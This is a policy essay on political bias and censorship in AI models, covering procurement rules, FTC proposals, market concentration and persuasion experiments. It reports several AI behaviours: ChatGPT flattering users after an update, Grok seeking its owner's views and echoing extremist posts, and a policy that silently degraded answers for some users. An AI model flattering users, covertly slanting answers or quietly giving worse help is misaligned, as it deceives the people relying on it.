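Rager and colleagues found that compression had brought back refusals in Perplexity's hosted version of R1 1776, and the company soon repaired it. Perplexity had advertised the model as uncensored, so it had a strong reason to agree that the refusals were a defect.

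In 2026, the Oversight Board reported that models refused to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as other governments. This pattern was harder to demonstrate than the problem with Gemini's soldiers, which anyone could see in a single picture, because it appeared only across hundreds of requests. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor asks companies to disclose how they train and test their models, and to say when government pressure has probably influenced an answer.

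*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains why this matters to people in free countries. Protesters in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia, even though Australian law allows the flyer. Calvert notes that the Board recommended that each company publish a policy on how it responds to government demands that conflict with human rights law. Neither Suzor nor Calvert mentions any company changing a model as a result, but Calvert was writing only weeks after the report, and a company could change its model without announcing it.

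DeepSeek is a clearer example of publicity failing. Journalists reported its app's censorship in January 2025, and researchers have documented it repeatedly since. In 2026 Vals AI found that DeepSeek's latest model still often refused sensitive questions about China. The company has to obey Chinese law, so bad press in the West is unlikely to outweigh the risk of offending its own government. Publicity works best when the developer already agrees that the behaviour is a flaw, as Google and Perplexity did.

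### Governments as customers

A large customer can ask for more than an ordinary user can. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order setting two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model should be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

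The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as memorandum M-26-04, sets out how agencies should apply the principles. They must write the principles into new contracts and ask every vendor for four things:

- the policy on acceptable use of the model;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test results;
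- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox.

An agency may also ask for much more revealing information, including the model's system prompts, the kinds of output its filters restrict, the training steps that affect its accuracy, and the vendor's own bias tests with their methods. It can also ask what training took place outside the United States, and whether the developer altered the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That last question would cover Chinese censorship rules as well as laws in Colorado or the European Union.

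Outside auditors struggle to tell whether a refusal came from training, a prompt or a filter. A vendor that answered every question would make this much easier. But agencies would mostly be relying on the vendor's account, because the memo advises them to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects trade secrets, and few agencies could learn much from the weights anyway, but it also means an agency can't check the answers the way Naseh and colleagues checked R1. The memo also doesn't require agencies to publish what they learn.

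The contract gives complaints some force. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Even then, the vendor could correct the problem only for federal users, for example by adding a system prompt for them.

M-26-04 doesn't require agencies to apply these terms to models they get under a free open source licence, although they should check such models before using them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

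Other parts of the government are now writing the principles into their own purchasing rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has drafted a contract clause that covers them. The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft dropped that qualification, so contractors would have to ensure compliance, even for models another company built.

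Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the GSA clause's unbiased AI terms and to the possible exclusion of open source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA made some changes in response to comments and issued the clause on or about 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives its effective date as 19 October. The Pentagon has also issued guidance on the two principles to its own buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

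### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from deceptive business practices, proposed a policy that would reach beyond government contracts. The draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covers companies that steer a model's answers towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". The FTC's members voted 2–0 to seek public comments. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the policy as a proposal at the end of August.

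The argument is that AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their products aim to give accurate answers and do what users ask, and reasonable customers believe this. A company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other aim is therefore deceiving its customers, which federal law already forbids.

*FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes two limits on liability. Companies aren't liable for ordinary mistakes, because the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering. They can also avoid liability by disclosing their aims prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect, though a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

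Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a previous FTC chair, thinks the FTC's proposed policy on AI bias is narrower than its language suggests (*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). In his reading, the FTC would police what companies claim about their models, not what the models answer. A company could legally offer a left-wing chatbot if it didn't pretend otherwise. If he is right, the proposal would make slants easier to see without necessarily removing any.

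Moriarty also doubts the legal basis. The FTC assumes that every AI company implicitly promises answers free of ideology. But in an earlier case against the manufacturer International Harvester, the commission refused to treat mere silence about a product as deception, because that would have expanded the definition almost without limit.

The policy could also affect people who correct open-weight models. Arnold & Porter warns that a company fine-tuning someone else's model might face an FTC inquiry, even if it can't control many of that model's features. The FTC could, for example, test Perplexity's promise of unbiased information against R1 1776's answers. Hirundo would have an easier defence, because the term "Westernization" makes the direction of the change clear.

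The FTC's theory fits DeepSeek's app fairly well, since DeepSeek presents the app as a general assistant while it follows Chinese political rules. But according to Calvert, all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. One of the examples involves a developer who secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts.

### Whose idea of neutrality

Critics object that these policies let the government impose its own politics in the name of neutrality, by labelling one side of a political argument a distortion. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation note that Trump's July 2025 order named the ideas it targeted, including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism. The FTC's draft likewise warns about "so-called 'equity'".

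The three groups also argue that there is no neutral model to go back to. A model straight from pre-training is not very useful, and to make it useful, people have to choose which answers to reward based on their values. The groups imagine the FTC requiring newspapers to carry a warning unless their reporting met a federal standard of accuracy. A later administration could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or climate change.

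The ACLU, Stanley's organisation, agrees with much of this. It cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media, in which the court held that the government may not rebalance private speech to suit its idea of fairness. The ACLU compares a developer's rules for its model to an editor's decisions. It therefore opposes federal correction of political bias in closed models, although one of its analysts complains that outsiders have no other way to fix them.

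The objection comes from the left and also from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) supports federal action against a patchwork of state AI laws but opposes "algorithmic speech-policing".

The government has a good reply on purchasing, since any customer may decide what to buy. Even the three digital rights groups concede that the July 2025 order may well be lawful for models the government procures. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to defend its policy as targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, rather than opinions.

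That second reply would be stronger if the FTC had shown equal concern about slants of every kind. Moriarty also contrasts the draft with chairman Andrew Ferguson's position in an earlier case against Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Ferguson objected on free speech grounds to a complaint about Snap's chatbot, at about the time several states accused the company of misleading the public about the chatbot's safety for children. The complaint he objected to is not public, so there may be a good explanation, but the contrast adds to the suspicion of selective enforcement.

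Central control also means that buying a model can have much the same effect as regulating it. If a company finds it cheaper to maintain one model than two, it may meet the terms of a federal contract by changing the model that the public uses. The government's contract would then influence millions of private conversations without any regulation.

### Discrimination law

The law reaches further when a model makes decisions about people. The ACLU, despite its objections to the FTC's draft, argues that governments may regulate AI used in hiring, housing and lending, because discrimination there is conduct rather than speech. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued Workday after being turned down for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used its screening tools. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed his discrimination claims to go ahead, without deciding whether the tools were biased.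 He didn't need the software's weights to bring the case.

Regulators have also acted against closed systems that got facts about people wrong. The ACLU cites the FTC's cases against RealPage and RentGrow, whose tenant-screening tools produced inaccurate reports. Some of RealPage's reports wrongly linked prospective tenants to criminal records. Such cases can change a product for everyone assessed with it, including people who never learn it was used. New York City also requires audits of automated hiring tools.

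The FTC's draft could make this kind of correction riskier. The commission argues that state laws against discrimination may push companies to alter accurate answers, and that complying with those laws is no defence for deceiving customers. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of treating the removal of bias as deception. The ACLU adds that biased systems are often inaccurate, and gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured men because they looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

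Moriarty thinks a company could comply with both sets of rules by telling customers that it adjusts its model to meet anti-discrimination law. Arnold & Porter is less sure that such a notice would satisfy the FTC.

The European Union's AI Act addresses bias more directly, but mostly discrimination rather than political bias. Article 10, which does not apply yet, covers high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants. It requires providers to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps to prevent them.

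Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, including their methods for detecting bias in training data where relevant, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that build products on such a model can complain to the office if they think its developer has broken the rules. These provisions don't require a model to be politically neutral, so a Chinese or American slant could be legal in Europe as long as it didn't lead to discrimination or break some other rule.

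### One fix for everyone, and one new bias

When any of these routes persuades a developer to act, a closed model has an advantage, because users don't have to install or choose anything to get the correction. In late April 2025, users complained that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing its release.

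The same episode shows the danger, because a single update had brought the flattery to a vast number of people. A company can introduce a political slant just as quickly, as xAI's change to Grok's prompt showed. Flattery and talk of "white genocide" are easy to notice, but a model could become slightly less willing to criticise one government without anyone noticing for months.

Outsiders who suspect such a change need an earlier version to compare with the new one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could make this comparison in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) because OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-4 through its API. They asked the March and June 2023 versions the same 100 sensitive questions. The March version answered 21% directly and the June version 5%. Many of the questions invited harmful or prejudiced answers, so the fall may have been an improvement. The researchers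 couldn't tell whether OpenAI had intended it.

OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it withdraws most models and at least three months for specialised ones such as the chat variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. An auditor who acts in time can record thousands of answers before a version disappears, but can't ask it new questions afterwards.

M-26-04 gives federal agencies some protection by encouraging them to consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds features or components. The public has no such arrangement. If ChatGPT's answer about Taiwan changes overnight, the cause could be new weights, a new system prompt, a new filter or chance.

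OpenAI is also retiring models that researchers have used for comparison. Naseh and colleagues used o3-mini-high as their relatively unbiased reference for judging R1, and OpenAI has scheduled o3-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026. The original GPT-5 and o3 are due to follow on 11 December. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI shut down the first in March 2026 and scheduled the second to shut down on the same day as o3-mini. Unless OpenAI makes a special arrangement, nobody outside the company will be able to run that comparison again.

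## How market dominance adds to the power of whoever controls a model

An unannounced change to ChatGPT's politics would matter more than the same change to a chatbot that few people use. Stanley had this in mind when he wrote of the "potential power" of a dominant language model. Each of the four steps in his argument rests on an assumption that may be false.

1. *Whoever controls a model can change its answers.* The change has to work as intended, and it doesn't always. Google wanted Gemini to draw a wider range of people and got Black soldiers in German uniforms.
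2. *The change reaches everyone who uses the model.* For this, users must all get their answers from the same source, and the model has to answer them in much the same way.
3. *The new answers influence some of those users.* People have to read them, believe them to some extent, and not hear the opposite from somebody they trust more.
4. *Few people can see the change or undo it.* Users must lack an earlier version for comparison, or a good alternative.

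Dominance matters most at the second step, because it determines how many people a change reaches. It also affects the fourth step, because if nearly everyone uses the same chatbot, fewer people see a different answer that might make them suspicious.

One company's decision can affect many websites at once. Search Engine Land reports that the visits ChatGPT sent to a group of websites fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in a single month, while visits from other chatbots held steady. The likely cause was a change to the model. In a similar episode, many sites lost half their ChatGPT traffic because the model had begun to favour Wikipedia and Reddit. Users did not have to be persuaded to accept these changes, and most probably never noticed that their answers relied on different sources.

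A political slant might not spread so evenly. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, varying the user's terminology, assumptions and personal details. When users stated their ideology, the models' answers shifted towards it. If a company gave its chatbot a conservative slant, left-wing users who had revealed their politics might therefore get less slanted answers.

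### How many people each company reaches

ChatGPT ranks first in all estimates of chatbot use, though the size of its lead varies. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency Momentic, uses the analytics company Similarweb's estimates of web visits. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a survey of American adults.

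| Chatbot | Company | Share of web visits to seven chatbots, October 2026 | US adults who ever use it, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 56.6% | 44% |
| Gemini | Google | 24.7% | 24% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 11.7% | 6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3.5% | no figure |
| Grok | xAI | 1.9% | 8% |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | 0.8% | no figure |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 0.7% | 17% |
| Meta AI | Meta | not counted | 14% |

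Copilot gets less than 1% of web visits, yet 17% of American adults say they use it. Most of them use it inside Windows and other Microsoft products, and visit figures don't capture that use. The figures also leave out large Chinese chatbots such as Doubao. ChatGPT looks far more dominant when apps are counted as well as websites. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts its share at more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

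Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on using models through an API, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. An earlier survey by another investment firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, gave OpenAI about 56% of companies' spending. Anthropic may have overtaken OpenAI between the two surveys, but their methods also differ. In both, a single company receives more than half the spending.

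The best-known estimate of how the market divides between open and closed models comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which used data from the platform OpenRouter. Closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens processed and about 96% of the revenue, although they cost six times as much on average. The study covers just under 1% of the market, and leaves out chatbots such as ChatGPT and people who run downloaded models on their own machines. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter's customers are more willing than most to use open models, so closed models probably had an even larger share among other API customers.

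The 80% figure is out of date for OpenRouter. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models processed 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, though closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending. The figure is still about right for businesses in general, where Menlo Ventures puts open models at 19% of usage and 4% of spending.

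However, token shares are a poor guide to influence over people. In November 2026, software that OpenRouter classifies as agents accounted for 79% of its tokens. An agent may process a whole folder of files dozens of times to finish one task, and no person reads most of that text. The chatbot figures are more relevant to the political part of the argument.

### Dominant companies, models and foundations

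A dominant company can apply one policy to every model it runs, even if no single model is dominant. OpenAI can run several models behind ChatGPT or replace one with another. Google can put Gemini models into Android, its search app and its office software.

On OpenRouter, no single model comes close to ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits. The leading model in the first week of December 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, handled about 12% of the tokens. The platform added about 1.8 new models a day in 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that the lead among open models there passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and that later releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the shares again.

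A model can also be dominant because other companies build on it, though their customers may never hear its name. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) recalls that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how programs reached GPT-3.5, and argues that a company controlling the API can steer what everyone else builds. Alibaba's Qwen has a similar position among open-weight models because many developers build on it.

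Market dominance gives OpenAI and Alibaba different kinds of power. OpenAI can change a hosted model after other companies have come to depend on it, which changes all their products too. Alibaba can't alter copies of Qwen that people have already downloaded, so its influence comes from what it trained into the weights before release. Hirundo found some of this influence in decision models sold by other companies. A closed model would therefore be much more useful than an open one to a government that wanted to respond to a crisis that began after the model's release.

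### Whether slanted models change people's minds

Two experiments on how slanted models influence Americans had rather different results. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each person chatted with a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. None of them knew which version they had, or that it might be biased.

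In the first task, people gave their opinion on an obscure subject, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve), asked the model about it, and gave their opinion again. Democrats who used the conservative model moved towards the conservative position, and their odds of a bigger shift in that direction were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral model. On subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral model, because the neutral model had already moved people to the left.

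In the second task, people played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, got the model's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. These are the average changes for people whose model had the opposite politics:

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
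| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

All eight changes went in the direction of the model's bias, but only four differed clearly from the changes with the neutral model: education in both groups, veterans among Democrats and public safety among Republicans. People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as people who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, though this is only a correlation.

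In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, which the researchers consider at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising. That average covers both models told to argue one side and models given no such instructions. The models told to argue one side moved people more than 10 points further than the others. The others had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the team had decided in advance would matter.

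This result gives more reason to worry about deliberate steering than about accidental bias. A model that leans slightly left because of its training text may not change many votes when people talk to it, but someone who can write its system prompt could make it much more persuasive. The finding doesn't fully agree with Fisher's study, in which a neutral model also shifted opinions. Fisher's topics were more obscure, and people who know nothing about a law may change their minds as soon as anyone describes it.

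A much larger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests that the effects of deliberate persuasion can last. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, and more than a third of the immediate effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which gives fact-checkers more errors to find.

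These effects would probably be weaker outside the laboratory. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, whereas most people ask it about other things. They gave their final opinions soon after the conversation, without hearing anyone argue against the model. Aldahoul and colleagues note that research on news, social media and campaigns usually finds small effects that fade quickly. But none of these experiments followed people who consult the same slanted model every day for years, as some users of a dominant chatbot do.

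A slanted model can affect people directly, without persuading anyone, when it is used to make decisions. If an employer uses one to choose applicants for interview, the applicants don't read its answers, so they can't be sceptical about them. If many employers use the same model, the same applicants may lose out at all of them.

### When several models share a bias

More models should make a society less dependent on the bias of any one of them. How much this helps depends on whether their biases differ.

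Suppose that *n* models have equal shares of the market, and give each model's bias a number: positive for a lean to the right, negative for a lean to the left, zero for neutral by some agreed standard. Let *σ* be the typical size of a bias (its standard deviation), and *ρ* the correlation between any two models' biases. A correlation of 0 means that one model's bias provides no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they are identical. The average bias across the whole market then has a typical size of:

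*σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)*

The formula comes from adding the variances of the *n* models, each *σ²*, to the covariances of their *n(n − 1)* ordered pairs, each *ρσ²*. Dividing the total by *n²* gives the variance of the average, *σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)*, and its square root is the result above.

| Number of models | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 2 | 0.71σ | 0.87σ | 0.97σ |
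| 5 | 0.45σ | 0.77σ | 0.96σ |
| 20 | 0.22σ | 0.72σ | 0.95σ |

If the biases are unrelated, having five models cuts the typical average bias by more than half. If the correlation is 0.5, it cuts the bias by less than a quarter, and adding more models cannot bring it below about 0.71σ. If the correlation is 0.9, competition makes almost no difference.

Real market shares are less equal than this. For unequal shares, the sum of the squared shares replaces *1/n* in the formula. That sum is about 0.40 for the seven chatbots in Momentic's figures. The typical average bias would be 0.63σ with no correlation and 0.84σ with a correlation of 0.5, so the seven chatbots provide about as much protection as two or three of equal size. With Graphite's estimate for ChatGPT, the figure for no correlation rises to more than 0.8σ.

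Factual errors, at least, are strongly correlated across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company resembled each other more, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. The best models, which most people want to use, may therefore provide the least variety.

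That 60% measures agreement on wrong answers, not political bias, so we can't simply use it as *ρ* in the formula. There is some evidence of shared bias too. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, every model that showed a bias showed it in the same direction, regardless of its maker. Waight and colleagues found that American models, like Chinese ones, were more favourable to Beijing when used in Chinese. An employer who switched models, or a Chinese speaker who switched chatbots, might find the same bias in the new one.

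Models seem to vary more in general political outlook. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote on American bills, court cases and survey questions, and found wide differences in overall ideology. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one question and to the right of committed Republicans on another. The correlation between models' biases therefore probably depends on the subject. It should be high among Chinese models on Taiwan, because the companies obey the same rules, but there is no reason for it to be high on American tax policy.

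The formula has two limits. It describes the average across all users, so someone who uses only one chatbot still gets all of that chatbot's bias. It also treats biases as accidents, which may cancel out, whereas a deliberate slant moves the average by its strength multiplied by the company's share. Judged by web visits, OpenAI would need a slant only a fifth as strong as Anthropic's to move the average as far, and a weaker slant is harder to notice.

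### Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok had four public failures in 2025, which provide an unusually detailed record of a company changing a model's politics. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed it.

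The unauthorised change behind Grok's talk of "white genocide" followed in May. xAI said on X the next day that someone had made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch for problems around the clock.

These measures didn't prevent the worst episode. On 8 July, four days after Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly, it praised Hitler in replies to users on X and called itself "MechaHitler". By then, xAI had added a line to the prompt it published on GitHub, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line. In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, in which outdated instructions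 had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones, and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

The next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI explained on 15 July that the model, when asked what it thought, had reasoned that it should look for what the company or Musk might have said. xAI changed the prompt again. If this explanation is correct, Grok inferred that its owner's political views mattered, although no one had told it to follow them.

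*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, 2025) describes Musk's influence on Grok's political answers. On 10 July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, a subject Musk often raises. The newspaper also tested Grok on 41 political questions and found that, by 11 July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half and to the left on about a third.

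Grok confirms the first step of the dominance argument, though xAI's changes often went further than it intended. It is weaker evidence for the fourth step. People noticed the crude changes within hours or days, partly because Grok replies to users in public on X, while ChatGPT's conversations are private. The shift on the 41 questions was much less conspicuous, and a newspaper had to test Grok systematically to measure it. No one seems to have measured whether any of these changes affected Grok users' opinions. Grok also has a small audience; ChatGPT gets about 30 times as many web visits.

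### Who can put pressure on the controller

Musk could get an answer changed overnight because he runs the company. In most companies, the owner's influence is less visible. A chief executive can set a policy on political answers without posting about it, and employees who write the prompts or grade the training answers may guess what management wants.

Owners' commercial interests also affect how a model treats its users. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Perplexity co-founder Konwinski describes a policy Anthropic adopted in 2026 that could silently make some answers worse when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected that the company was altering the model's behaviour without telling users, and Anthropic gave way. Konwinski thinks the company's mistake was that it "assumed the decision was theirs to make". The policy was not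 political, but the same technique would work for a political purpose. A model could give worse help to one party's campaign staff, who would find it difficult to prove.

Governments can pressure model owners, as China does through its rules on public AI services and the United States does through its terms for buying models. A company with a large market share is an attractive target because one order or contract reaches more people. It may also be better able to resist, since it can afford lawyers and its customers would miss its models if they became unavailable.

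In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

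The judges took seriously the same power that worries Stanley, though they were concerned for the military rather than the public. Their argument would apply to almost any closed model, because the company that runs it can change it. The Pentagon could avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer couldn't alter it. It would still have to worry about whatever the developer had trained into the weights.

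The September ruling also gives the government more leverage over AI companies. If the government can label a company a risk after a disagreement about what a model may do, other companies have a reason to accept its terms. The courts have not settled the limits of this power. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

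Large customers can pressure a company too, but only if they have an alternative. The Pentagon could threaten to do without Claude. A small business whose software depends on one company's API has much less bargaining power, and an individual subscriber has almost none.

### Competition, switching and scepticism

Sceptics of the dominance argument can point out that AI companies lose their lead easily. ChatGPT's share of visits to the seven chatbots fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, before recovering slightly. In the 20 months to October, Gemini's share rose from 5.6% to 24.7% and Claude's from 1.4% to 11.7%. Stanley himself wrote in 2025 that domination by one organisation looked "less and less likely", and that no organisation or country could keep a breakthrough to itself for long.

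ChatGPT's falling market share is good evidence against a permanent monopoly, but it is less reassuring about a bias that exists now. The share fell because rivals grew, while ChatGPT's monthly visits stayed between 5.35 billion and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026. There was no mass departure of users that might have pressured the company to correct a slant.

Many businesses use more than one company's models. In panel data that a16z cites, about 85% of companies used OpenAI and about 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both. They could easily compare the two on a political question, but few have any reason to, since they mostly buy models for work such as programming.

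Nagle and Yue provide the best evidence that customers switch models more slowly than they should. They found that open models matched the performance of the leading closed ones within three to six months, yet customers kept paying for closed models that were more expensive and did worse on standard tests. Moving these customers to better open models would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved an estimated $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. Nagle and Yue could not tell whether customers stayed because of switching costs, brand loyalty, distrust of foreign models or a lack of information. Customers who did not switch when published prices and test scores favored open models would probably not switch because of a political slant that nobody had reported.

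OpenRouter's figures for 2026 weaken this argument, because its customers moved most of their tokens to open-weight models within a year. But those customers were developers with large bills to reduce, using a platform designed for switching between models. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years has less to gain from leaving and may not want to lose old conversations.

Users may also discount what a model tells them if they think it is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested this with conversations in which a model tried to correct people's misconceptions. Without any warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who got a short warning about the model's political bias, and by 0.86 among those who got a stronger one. The warnings thus weakened the effect by roughly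 a quarter. A politician could therefore help protect a falsehood by accusing an accurate chatbot of bias.

Scepticism helps only people who have some reason to be sceptical. Fisher's participants got no warning about the bias, and those who noticed it were swayed as much as the others. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether explicitly warning people about a bias works better than leaving them to notice it.

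Competition could even worsen one kind of slant, the tendency of models to agree with each customer. *Framing the Narrative* found that models already lean this way. A company that tilts every answer towards its owner's politics will annoy many customers, who may leave, but almost nobody will be annoyed by a model that agrees with them, and people who like what they hear have no reason to switch.

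## How many users alternatives and corrected copies reach

Most people who download R1 take DeepSeek's original rather than Perplexity's corrected copy, R1 1776. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for R1 1776 shows 57,030 downloads in the month before 17 November 2025. DeepSeek's listing from roughly the same time shows 1.21 million for the original, about 21 times as many. DeepSeek's May 2025 update had another 476,000 downloads, and seven small models distilled from R1 and its update had about 8.4 million in total.

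Developers who build new models also prefer the original R1. Hugging Face listed 285 fine-tuned versions of R1, including R1 1776, but only 11 fine-tuned versions of R1 1776.

Download counts give a rough idea of which models developers try out, but they are a poor measure of how many people read a model's answers. A company that starts new servers every day may download the same weights hundreds of times, while a hosting company can download them once and serve a million customers. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that people can run an open-weight model on any adequate computer, so no central source records all the use. The download count for R1 1776 also leaves out everyone who used it through Perplexity's own service.

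Some altered copies are much more popular. Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning* reports 552,026 downloads for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. But whoever made it set out to remove all refusals, which doesn't necessarily remove a political slant. Enterprise DNA recommends it for cheap internal tasks "where content policy doesn't matter", so its popularity is weak evidence that people want political corrections.

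### Apps, hosts and new releases

Most people never choose between an original model and a corrected copy. Someone who opens DeepSeek's app gets DeepSeek's model, and a business that rents a model usually picks one from a hosting company's catalogue.

Large companies tend to offer the original models. NVIDIA (2025) added the May 2025 update of R1 to its catalogue 12 days after DeepSeek published it, and described it as ready for commercial use. Dell's catalogue for business customers uses DeepSeek's own description of the original R1. Customers who want a corrected copy may have to use a more specialised service. Featherless (*Qwen3 4B Instruct China Uncensored*) offers a small corrected model and recommends it to researchers and journalists, although the model scored only 2.54 out of 5 on a test of refusals about China.

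Hosting companies have little reason to switch to corrected copies, because their customers worry mostly about privacy rather than censorship. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) describes widespread fear that DeepSeek sends users' data to China. Amazon's cloud service, which offers a version of R1, told ChinaFile that it does not share customers' questions or answers with the companies that make the models. This addresses the privacy concern but does not change what the model says about Tiananmen.

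The original is also cheaper to host per customer. A corrected copy of R1 needs as much hardware as R1, and a host has to keep that hardware ready whether or not anyone is using it. If the copy attracts a twentieth as many customers, each has to cover a much larger share of the cost. This may be why no company on OpenRouter still serves Microsoft's corrected copy of R1.

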